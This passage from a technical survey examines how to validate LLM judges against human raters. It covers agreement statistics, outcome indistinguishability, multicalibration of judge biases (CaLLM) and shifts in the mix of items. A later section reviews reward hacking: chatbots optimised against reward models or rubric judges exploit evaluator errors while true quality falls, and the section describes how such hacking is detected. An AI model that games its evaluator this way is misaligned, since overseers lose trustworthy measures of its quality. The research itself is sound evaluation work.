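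The evidence that four real judges agree with people unusually well is thin. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813, which is only 0.012 above the experts' average. Bagel-34b counts as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a higher kappa of 0.806. This can happen because, according to Han and colleagues, the human average varies with the LLM in the group. The published z-scores imply an average near 0.78, not the 0.801 given for the experts alone. The standard deviation comes from just three pairs of people. If the limit for a human-like judge were 1.5 instead of 1, all four would count as human-like.

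A human-like kappa also doesn't imply outcome indistinguishability. Suppose that a judge approves all short answers and a randomly chosen 60% of long ones. It agrees with a rater on 70% of the short answers and 46% of the long ones, or 58% overall. Its kappa is 0.16, the same as a human's, so its z-score is 0. But it approves 80% of all answers, while people approve 50%, so a distinguisher that only counts approvals has an advantage of 0.30. Kappa doesn't reveal that the judge approves too many long answers because its high agreement on short answers offsets its low agreement on long ones.

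The expert annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot with 350 tasks before joining the main study, and they had a reference answer for every item. This left little room for differences of opinion. When nearly all annotators give the same verdict, a random expert's label usually matches the majority label, so agreement becomes a much better guide to indistinguishability. The results are harder to extend to questions that leave more room for opinion, such as which of two poems is better.

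"Super-consistent" refers to agreement with people, and a judge can be super-consistent in this sense while giving different verdicts on the same item. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that LLM judges often gave the same text different scores on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. Outcome indistinguishability allows such variation, but a distinguisher that receives two verdicts on each item can check whether the judge's variation matches the variation among people.

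### Whose verdict counts

When raters disagree, the same judge can pass or fail depending on what the researcher treats as the human verdict. Three choices are common.

- One random rater's verdict. An evaluator should then give short answers in the worked population a score of 0.7.
- The majority verdict. With three independent raters, the correct score is 0.784, and with a very large panel it is 1. The judge that approves every short answer and rejects every long one is then exactly right.
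- The distribution of verdicts on each item. The evaluator must then also reproduce how often two raters differ over the same answer, which takes at least two verdicts per item to check.

An evaluator that passes for one choice can fail for another. If the auditor replaced single verdicts with the majority of three, the advantage for the graded evaluator would rise from 0 to 0.084, and the evaluator would fail at ε = 0.05.

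A majority vote also discards consistent minority opinions. Suppose one member of a panel of five always finds a certain kind of joke offensive and the other four never do. A judge that never objects to these jokes gives the majority label every time, so its advantage probability on them is 1. An evaluator that had to match a random panel member would need to predict, on average, a probability of about 0.2 that these jokes are found offensive. How close to 0.2 the average had to be would depend on how common such jokes were.

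Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and offer ways to give more weight to items that a single annotator flagged, to annotators from affected groups, or to labels such as hate speech. Researchers have to decide beforehand which objections deserve the extra weight, and the result depends on that decision.

The paper offers a different version of the test for tasks where one expert is much better than the other available raters. This version treats the expert's label as the ground truth and checks whether the LLM matches it at least as well as non-experts do. The paper concedes that weak non-experts would make the LLM look good, and that the procedure can't fully prevent this.

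### Raters who could have given either answer

Even a single rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. Asked whether a comment is toxic, she may think it depends on the context, but she has to pick one answer if the form offers only "yes" and "no". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choices with response sets, in which a rater ticks every answer she considers reasonable. She can then respond to a yes-or-no question with only yes, only no, or both.

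Forced choices don't determine the response sets. Let β be the probability that a rater who picked "no" would also have ticked "yes". If β is the same for all raters and items, then

share who consider "yes" reasonable = share who picked "yes" + β × share who picked "no"

In the worked example, 30% of raters approve a long answer. If β = 0, only those 30% consider approval reasonable. If β = 0.5, half of the other 70% do too, which brings the share to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%. A company that shows an answer when at least half of raters consider approval reasonable would withhold long answers if β = 0 and show them if β = 0.5, although the recorded verdicts are identical.

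Guerdan and colleagues compared judges selected with the usual agreement measures to judges selected with response sets, using nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks. The judges selected with the usual measures sometimes performed worse, by as much as 31%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the design for eight LLMs. Each item had at least three human ratings. The researchers asked every LLM about each item ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set. They then chose the best judge by each agreement measure and tested it on filtering content, where it had to make the same decisions as people, and on estimating how common a property was, such as the share of summaries that were fluent.

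The LLMs differed widely in how they handled a forced choice, with β ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 when they judged the fluency of summaries. An agreement measure based on forced choices can therefore lower a judge's score for picking a different answer from the raters, even when the judge and the raters consider both answers reasonable. In one comparison on this task, an agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error by 28 percentage points.

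Measures that compared only the most common label did worse than some that compared whole distributions. The best measure for forced choices was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which ranks judges in the same order as log loss. It stayed close to the researchers' own measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3 for people. That measure is the squared distance between the share of people and the share of judge responses that include each answer. It can also be used with existing forced-choice data, because 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate the relation between the two almost as well as complete information.

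The study's main weakness is that it had no response sets from people. Guerdan and colleagues tried different values of β for human raters, within the range they had measured for LLMs, and kept β constant across the items in each task. They show that forced choices can mislead, but the size of the effect depends on how real raters would respond.

Outcome indistinguishability has the same limitation if the verdicts are forced choices, because it is only as informative as the verdicts it uses. An evaluator could match the distribution of forced choices exactly for every item and still be wrong about how many raters consider an answer acceptable. The definition also works with response sets. The evaluator then gives each item three probabilities, one for each possible set, and the distinguishers receive response sets instead of single answers. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" to the form has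 much the same effect, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend it where possible.

### When the raters are wrong

More detailed verdicts don't help if the raters share a mistake. An evaluator that is indistinguishable from biased raters must reproduce their bias in every group that its distinguishers can detect. Agreement tests have the same problem, as in the earlier example of answers that cite invented sources.

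Raters approve 60% of those answers. If three raters judge each answer independently, a judge that checks sources and rejects every answer has an advantage probability of 0.784, compared with 0.904 for a rater. At ε = 0.1, it therefore fails however many such answers the researcher collects. A judge that approves every answer despite the invented sources has an advantage probability of 0.936, compared with 0.856 for a rater, and passes. Both judges would fail outcome indistinguishability at a small tolerance.

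The simplest reply is to choose better raters. If experts who look up every source approve 5% of such answers, an evaluator that matches them will score these answers about 0.05 on average. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts wherever possible for this reason. But expert verdicts are expensive, and experts can share mistakes too.

One can also keep the ordinary verdicts but aim at a corrected version of them. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal* (2023), Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum consider predictions of success in a world that treats some groups unfairly. They ask when a program can learn to predict what would happen in a better world using only outcomes from the real one. They answer with a condition on the rule that turns real probabilities into ideal ones.

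If experts approve 5% of the answers with invented sources and ordinary raters approve 60%, the rule could correct for this by dividing each answer's probability of approval by 12. Ordinary raters' verdicts are enough to learn the corrected averages, because dividing every probability in a group by 12 also divides the group's average by 12. But the number 12 has to come from elsewhere, such as a small sample that experts have checked. It may also be wrong for some kinds of answer, for example if ordinary raters are good at spotting invented newspaper articles but not invented court cases.

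Approval probabilities are much harder to learn once they are rounded to 0 or 1 to remove the raters' random disagreements. Suppose raters approve 70% of short answers. Rounding would raise that average to 1 if each answer had a 0.7 chance of approval, but would leave it at 0.7 if each answer were already certain to pass or fail. It is often impossible to tell which is the case from a single verdict per answer.

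## Experiments that correct LLM judges for group errors

A developer whose LLM judge differs from human raters can keep the model and correct its scores, using items that people have already judged. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way of doing this called CaLLM, which applies multicalibration to judges that compare two answers. The score is the probability that a human prefers the first answer. The paper concentrates on three biases:

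- Position bias: the judge favours an answer because it comes first or second.
- Verbosity bias: the judge favours longer answers whatever their quality.
- Family bias: the judge favours answers written by models from its own family.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in judges that handle images as well as text. The biases also vary between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured verbosity bias, with positive values meaning a preference for longer answers, at +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A fixed length penalty would help correct Llama and Gemini but would make Claude's bias worse, because Claude already prefers shorter answers.

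People have preferences about length too, so CaLLM counts only a gap between the judge's scores and the human verdicts as bias. It measures this gap within a group and a range of scores.

### One correction for every item

The usual remedy is global calibration, in which the corrected score depends only on the original score. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Isotonic regression allows any correction that doesn't reverse the order of the scores.

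Temperature scaling with a single constant can be enough to calibrate a judge overall. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports near-perfect calibration for a small trained judge after scaling with a constant of 1.75. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fits one temperature per judge and reports close calibration to human choices on the LMArena 140K votes, and for five of seven judges on a second collection of votes.

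The correction has to suit the error. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which pools the verdicts of several LLMs, found that temperature scaling can't fix asymmetric errors and that isotonic regression overfits when there are few distinct scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression and 300 scores from an expert panel to correct three LLMs that graded diagnoses too strictly. Their average then matched the experts', but the correction raised every grade towards the maximum of 5, which compressed the range. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the judge's whole distribution of grades to the human one. A distinguisher that sees only the grades should then be unable to tell the judge's from the humans', but one that also sees the answers might still be able to.

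No global correction can fix an error that depends on something other than the score. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to a set of pairs, and the first answer is the longer one in half of them. Humans prefer the first answer in 60% of the pairs where it is longer and 80% of the pairs where it is shorter. Global calibration lowers every score to 0.7, which is right on average but 0.1 too high when the first answer is longer and 0.1 too low when it is shorter. Human verdicts then favour the shorter answer 60% of the time, while verdicts drawn from the calibrated scores favour it 50% of the time, so a distinguisher that checks whether the verdict favours the shorter answer has an advantage of 0.10.

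*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a global length correction for reward models. When answers to many prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those, reward still depended on length or the correction overshot. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested two length corrections on five reward models and argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

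Reward models can also be retrained to correct several biases at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on altered answers and compared their preferences with people's. The models' preference rate for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, while the human rate was 33.7%. Their preference rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead aims for similar accuracy on two subsets split by answer length. A model could achieve this without matching human preference rates in either subset.

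In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also adapt their method to each item. They use features of the text to predict which of ten LLMs will agree with experts, then average the scores of the most reliable ones. This raised the correlation with expert scores, but scores can correlate with expert scores without being calibrated.

### How CaLLM finds the groups

CaLLM has three steps:

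1. The judge reads the question and both answers once and states, as a number, its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and condenses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad receives these numbers, the judge's score and the human preference for each pair, and learns a corrected score.

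The subtraction removes much of what the answers have in common, such as their topic, and keeps how they differ.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, designed the algorithm at Meta for developers who can't list the groups that matter. In each round it trains small decision trees to predict the human verdict from the features and the current score. It then updates the score:

new log-odds = θ · (old log-odds + output of the trees)

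The factor θ is chosen to minimise log loss and is usually close to 1. Each leaf of a tree is a group of items within a range of scores, such as pairs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 in which the first answer is much longer. If the average score in a leaf differs from the human preference rate there, changing the scores reduces log loss, so the trees find the groups where the judge is wrong. A correction moves items into other score ranges and can create new gaps, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores. This resembles the construction by Dwork and colleagues, with trees as the distinguishers.

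MCGrad stops when another round would increase the log loss on held-out data. If the first round would increase it, the scores stay unchanged.

On 11 public tabular datasets, such as census records, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a simple predictor by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Tax and colleagues note that this contradicts a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues, in which isotonic regression was often competitive with multicalibration. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Its safeguard against harm is incomplete, since overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of a second set of 65 Meta models. The researchers examined a sample of failures from the first set and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data. They did not test MCGrad on text.

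### The experiment

The CaLLM study used five datasets. PKU has 73,900 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, and people labeled the more helpful answer in each pair. ArenaExpl (53,800 pairs) and PPE (10,200) contain votes by chatbot users. MT-Bench has 709 pairs, each labeled with the majority verdict of one or more annotators. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, but its labels are verified judgments of correctness, so it is a weaker test of how well a judge matches human preferences. The researchers discarded ties from the three datasets of votes.

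The judge, which also supplied the embeddings, was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers split each dataset into five parts and tested CaLLM on each part after fitting it on the other four. They kept all pairs with the same question in the same part. PKU has no answers from models in the judge's family, which leaves 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

The experiments compared CaLLM with the raw judge and four other methods. BPC runs the judge on the two answers in both orders and averages the results. CalibraEval also uses both orders and learns a correction for position. PORTIA interleaves the two answers in one prompt. LenControl estimates how answer length affects the judge's preference, then predicts what that preference would be if the answers were equally long.

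To measure a group's error, the researchers sort its pairs by score and find the range of scores where the gaps between verdicts and scores have the largest sum. The table gives the largest group error for each bias, in the paper's percentage units. Each cell lists the error for the raw judge, then for CaLLM, then for CaLLM with the three biases' groups as extra features.

| Dataset | Position | Verbosity | Family |
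|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 12.3 → 2.8 → 2.6 | 22.5 → 5.6 → 2.8 | not measurable |
| ArenaExpl | 16.1 → 3.7 → 2.5 | 16.2 → 4.5 → 2.6 | 16.1 → 2.6 → 2.5 |
| PPE | 15.0 → 5.4 → 3.7 | 16.1 → 7.5 → 4.0 | 15.0 → 4.8 → 4.6 |
| RewardBench | 7.4 → 6.9 → 4.7 | 13.1 → 5.2 → 4.7 | 6.8 → 5.2 → 4.6 |
| MT-Bench | 15.9 → 13.4 → 12.5 | 16.2 → 13.5 → 12.3 | 12.0 → 11.9 → 11.6 |

CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations, without being given the groups. Compared with the raw judge, it reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for verbosity and 46% for family. All three exceptions were on the small datasets. BPC did better on position in RewardBench and family in MT-Bench, and LenControl did better on family in RewardBench. CaLLM barely reduced the errors on MT-Bench, which had fewer than 600 pairs available for fitting.

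Naming the groups lowered every figure in the table. The reduction was largest for verbosity, where the error fell by a further 43% to 49% on the three large datasets.

The raw judge is a weak baseline. On those three datasets its log loss was between 0.73 and 0.76, worse than the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 would give. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats this kind of excessive confidence as a general problem of LLM judges. The excessive confidence also inflates the biases in the table. On ArenaExpl the raw judge's error was 16.1 for position, for family and for 1,000 groups formed from the embeddings, which suggests that most of the error was unrelated to position or family.

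Platt scaling, which learns from the same human preferences as CaLLM, is therefore a fairer comparison. It reduced the family error on ArenaExpl from 16.1 to 3.9, close to CaLLM's 2.6. But it reduced the verbosity error on PKU only from 22.5 to 18.6, while CaLLM reduced it to 5.6. CaLLM beat both Platt and temperature scaling in all 14 combinations. The results for length give the clearest evidence that group correction is needed.

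CaLLM raised accuracy over the raw judge by about 4.6 percentage points on average and reduced log loss by about 24%. Platt scaling alone achieved more than half of the reduction in log loss on every dataset except RewardBench, but it added only one or two points of accuracy, compared with two to seven for CaLLM. Some of CaLLM's gain may come from the embeddings, which let MCGrad learn directly which answers people prefer. Training a model on the embeddings without the judge's score would show how much, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

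The results mostly held for a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, where CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations. They held less strongly with embeddings from a small separate model, which a developer would need if the judge were available only through an online service. With these embeddings, verbosity errors were higher on all five datasets.

### Groups the algorithm isn't told about

CaLLM can correct a group it has never been told about if the embedding carries enough information. The paper proves a bound on the remaining bias in a group g, within a band of scores B:

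bias ≤ (ατ + Pr[B] · (λφ + ψχ)) / Pr[g and B]

- ατ is the calibration error that MCGrad still permits.
- λ is the size of the judge's error that the embedding doesn't reveal, and φ is the part of group membership that it doesn't reveal.
- χ limits the systematic error still visible in the embedding, and ψ measures how badly the trees approximate what the embedding does reveal about the group.

The last four quantities appear in products, so one small factor can offset a large one. The embedding doesn't have to identify the group if it shows where the judge makes errors.

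Suppose the embedding in the worked population reveals neither because it is the same for all items, and every score is 0.5. Every score is then off by 0.2, so λ = 0.2, while φ = 0.5 and the other terms are zero. The bound for long answers is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the error. The paper uses an example of this form to prove that the term λφ can't be removed in general. Supplying answer length as a feature makes φ and ψ zero and leaves only the error that MCGrad permits.

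Trees predicted the groups from the embedding and score with a median accuracy of 92% for verbosity, 98% for family and 76% for position. On PKU they predicted position no better than chance, yet CaLLM cut the position error there from 12.3 to 2.8. The paper attributes this to the products in the bound. Overconfidence is probably part of the explanation too, since Platt scaling, which doesn't use position, reduced the error to 5.3.

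Nobody can calculate the bound for a real judge, because λ depends on the true probability of each human verdict. As a practical check, the researchers measured errors on the 1,000 groups formed from embeddings of the question and both answers. The median reduction in error was about 52%, compared with 25% for BPC. These groups come from the same kind of information that MCGrad searches, so the test is weak evidence about errors on groups defined by features that embeddings miss.

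### When correction makes the judge more accurate

A correction changes accuracy only on pairs where it moves the score across 0.5. The paper proves that

gain in accuracy ≥ Γ − ζ

where Γ is the average of |2p(x) − 1| over all pairs, with p(x) the corrected score and unchanged decisions counted as zero. ζ is the allowance for remaining calibration errors. The result requires the corrected scores to be multicalibrated on two groups, the pairs where the raw judge chose the first answer and those where it chose the second.

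For example, suppose the correction reverses 10% of the decisions, and the new scores for those pairs are all 0.6 or 0.4. If the scores are right, people agree with the new decision 60% of the time and with the old one 40%, so accuracy rises by 20 percentage points on those pairs and 2 points overall. Calibration errors could cancel this gain if ζ were 0.02 or more. With perfect multicalibration, every reversal with a new score other than 0.5 improves expected accuracy.

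### Which distinguishers still succeed

The paper does not mention outcome indistinguishability. But multicalibration is equivalent to indistinguishability at the sample-access level, so one can infer that a judge multicalibrated on these groups passes the tests of distinguishers that check length, position or family together with the score.

The paper's results also limit how large some advantages can be. If a distinguisher checks for one group, one range of scores and a verdict for the first answer, its advantage is the group's error over that range, as a plain difference between verdicts and scores, times the group's share of all pairs. The paper reports errors as multiples, M, of the chance variation expected from a perfectly calibrated judge. Since that variation is largest when all scores are 0.5, on a test part with n pairs

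advantage ≤ M / (2√n)

For verbosity on PKU, where n is about 14,800, correction lowers M from 32.9 to 7.7, so the limit falls from 0.14 to 0.03. Naming the groups lowers the limit to 0.016. On MT-Bench, where n is about 142, the limit is still 0.09 after correction.

The paper treats a value of M below 4.71 as no strong evidence of miscalibration, and CaLLM meets this criterion in 12 of 14 combinations. The raw judge already met it in five, including all three on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has so few pairs that a judge could meet the criterion with an advantage of nearly 0.2.

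Several kinds of distinguisher could still tell the corrected judge from people. The named verbosity groups record only which answer is longer, so a distinguisher that tests whether one answer is three times as long may detect an error that cancels within the group. One that adds up small errors from many groups can have a larger advantage than any single group allows. One that checks whether a cited source exists can succeed if the embedding doesn't contain that information. Because the researchers left out ties, the corrected scores don't predict how often people have no preference.

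A distinguisher with oracle access could also submit the same two answers in reverse order. If the second score contains information about human preferences that the first lacks, the distinguisher gains an advantage by comparing both scores with the verdict. CaLLM's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it concerns average errors within groups and the judge scores each pair in only one order.

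## Changed inputs and information that only humans have

Outcome indistinguishability describes how an evaluator performs on one population of items. A company that replaces its raters with the evaluator will use it on other items, some of them from chatbots trained to score well on that evaluator. Raters may also know things about an item that the evaluator's inputs leave out. An evaluator that meets the standard can be a poor replacement for people in either situation.

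### When the mix of items changes

Suppose long answers rise from 50% to 90% of the population in the worked example, while raters still approve 30% of long answers and 70% of short ones. Raters now approve 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of all answers. The graded evaluator's average score also falls to 34%, but the constant evaluator still predicts 50%, which was the correct average before the change.

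Let w(x) be the frequency of item x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. Here w is 1.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. Weighting the old items by w turns old averages into new ones, so

average of (p*(x) − p(x)) over new items = average of w(x) · (p*(x) − p(x)) over old items

For the constant evaluator, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.16, which is the gap between 34% and 50%.

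A distinguisher could have found this error before the change. If w never exceeds some number W, let the distinguisher output 1 on an approved item with probability w(x)/W, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage on the old items is the size of the right-hand side divided by W. If the class contains this distinguisher and the evaluator passes at ε, then

error in the new average ≤ W · ε

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, developed this idea for surveys and medical studies. The usual method there is propensity scoring, in which a statistician estimates w from unlabelled data on both populations and reweights the old outcomes. She has to do this again for every new population. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the old population alone and require it to be multiaccurate for a whole collection of possible weights. If the average of c(x) · (y − p(x)) is within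 α of zero for every function c in the collection, then in any new population

error in the new average ≤ α + average of |w(x) − c(x)| over old items

where c is the member of the collection closest to w. Nobody needs to know in advance which shift will occur, as long as the collection contains something close to it.

They tested this on two American health surveys of about 20,000 people each, by predicting who would die within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, which had a different mix of people. A random forest trained on the first survey missed the second survey's rate by 1.1 percentage points. Correcting it for multiaccuracy reduced the error to 0.5 points, compared with 2.4 for ordinary propensity scoring. The correction also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75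 and over.

A second experiment showed how much the choice of functions matters. Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts in survey data on voting. A predictor corrected with decision trees had little error when a decision tree generated the shift but considerable error when a logistic formula did.

The guarantee covers only the average over the new population. For the evaluator to pass against a distinguisher D on that population, the average of w(x) · g(x) · (p*(x) − p(x)) over the old items must be small, where g(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0) as before. The old class therefore has to cover the products of weights and distinguishers, as well as each separately. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a result on when multicalibration itself transfers, and *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty.

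All these results assume that the probability of approval for a given item stays the same. If raters become stricter, or if the evaluator sees only length and the new long answers are worse than the old ones, no weighting of the old verdicts will reveal the change.

### When a model trains against the evaluator

Training a chatbot to earn high scores changes the mix of answers in a way that depends on the evaluator. In the hidden-feature example, humans approve exactly the correct answers. If the chatbot ends up writing only short, incorrect ones, humans will reject all of them, but the graded evaluator will still predict 70% approval.

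Short, incorrect answers made up 15% of the old population and make up all of the new one, so w is about 6.7 for them and 0 for everything else. No function of length comes close to this w. A distinguisher able to check correctness could have output 1 on short, incorrect, approved answers. It would have had an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 on the old items, and multiplying by 6.7 gives the full error of 0.70.

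The graded evaluator neither rewards nor penalises incorrect answers relative to correct ones of the same length, so training could drift towards incorrect answers if they are easier to write. A chatbot may also start producing answers that never occurred in the old population. For these answers, w is infinite, and the old verdicts provide no guarantee about how the evaluator will judge them.

A simpler way to optimise against an evaluator is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most n times as common, so W is at most n. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 at n = 1,000 would then require a tolerance of 0.00005 and a class that includes the right distinguisher. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller.

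In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges, because collecting enough human verdicts was too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

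They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln w(x) over the new answers. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 at n = 1,000. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first and later falls, while the score from the reward model in training keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

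Larger reward models and more training labels both gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

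Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, then selecting for a higher score still raises expected quality, by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

for each point of score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. A falling gold score therefore points to errors that optimisation can seek out, such as a preference for some feature that people don't value. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction by splitting an LLM judge's score into true reward, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that accumulates on the bias while the true reward stops rising.

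Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit them. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-n sampling with n up to 405. The standard model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored those answers lowest.

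Several 2026 studies concern training with rubrics, where an LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria and the reward is the weighted share it marks as satisfied. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect reward hacking in this setting. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's answers to questions unlike those used in training. A sign of reward hacking is that the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls. A training judge that was always too generous by the same amount could not cause this, because the gap between the two scores would stay constant. To counter reward hacking, *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never optimises against the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before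 training begins.

Training against a judge doesn't always make answers worse. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that looks up documents before it answers, then scored its answers with two judges that weren't given the rubric. Adding the rubric to the reward raised one judge's score from 0.637 to 0.648 at the smaller of two retrieval depths and from 0.644 to 0.654 at the larger. These gains are small, and training may not yet have reached the point where quality starts to fall.

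None of these results comes from human verdicts on the optimised answers. A widening gap between two automated judges shows that at least one of them has moved away from human judgement, but we can only presume that the stronger judge is closer to it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support for this. Its reference panel consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a criterion counts as met only if all three agree. Each model scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders in medicine and science, about as high as human graders score with each other. But these scores are averages over a fixed set of answers, and a trained model might learn to produce answers on which the panel and human graders differ.

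The direct remedy is to collect human verdicts on the new model's answers and use them to correct the evaluator. Prover-estimator debate builds this into its proof, since the estimator only has to pass the indistinguishability test on claims its current opponent produces.

### Testing whether experts add information

Raters in the hidden-feature example know whether an answer is correct, but the evaluator's only input is the answer's length. Rohan Alur and co-authors examine how to detect such extra knowledge in two studies. Unlike in the setting discussed so far, the outcome in these studies is a medical fact or another event, and the human expert is a second predictor competing with the algorithm.

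*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. A physician can also ask questions and might learn that a patient takes blood thinners, which the score does not include. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned after being sent home.

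| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

By these figures the score is at least as good as the physicians. That doesn't settle whether they know something that it lacks, because an expert can have valuable information and still use the rest of the evidence badly. The test therefore looks only at patients whom the score can't tell apart:

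1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. In each pair, swap the two admission decisions with probability 1/2.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If physicians know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, they should do no better than chance at choosing which of two patients with identical facts to admit. Swapping the two decisions changes the number of correct ones only when the patients had different outcomes and the physicians treated them differently, which happened in 44 of 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. Chance would produce this about as often as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, so this is very strong evidence that the physicians had extra information.

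The result is weaker evidence of how useful that information is. Physicians admitted most patients, so most pairs could provide no evidence either way. The result also applies only to these nine inputs, and an algorithm with access to the full medical record might have the same information as the physicians. The decision to admit could have affected the outcome, although Alur and colleagues note that a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

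Almost no two X-rays or pieces of free text are identical. One solution mentioned in the paper is to pair cases by an algorithm's prediction instead of by its inputs. The test then checks whether the expert adds anything to that prediction. An auditor of an LLM judge could similarly pair answers that received equal scores.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that look the same to a whole class of algorithms. A set S of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class,

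|covariance of f(x) and y within S| ≤ α

Knowing that a case belongs to S may be very informative, but within S no algorithm in the class says much more about the outcome. Multicalibration gives a way to divide the population into such sets. Within each one, Alur and colleagues fit a simple linear prediction of the outcome from the expert's opinion ŷ, and prove that

squared error with the expert + 4 · (covariance of ŷ and y)² ≤ squared error of any f in the class + 2α

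where everything is an average within the set. If the expert's opinion is unrelated to the outcome there, the fit ignores it. For the short answers in the hidden-feature example, the best squared error from length alone is 0.21. An expert who checks correctness has a covariance of 0.21 with the verdict, so the formula promises an improvement of at least 4 × 0.21² = 0.18. The actual improvement is 0.21, since her error is zero.

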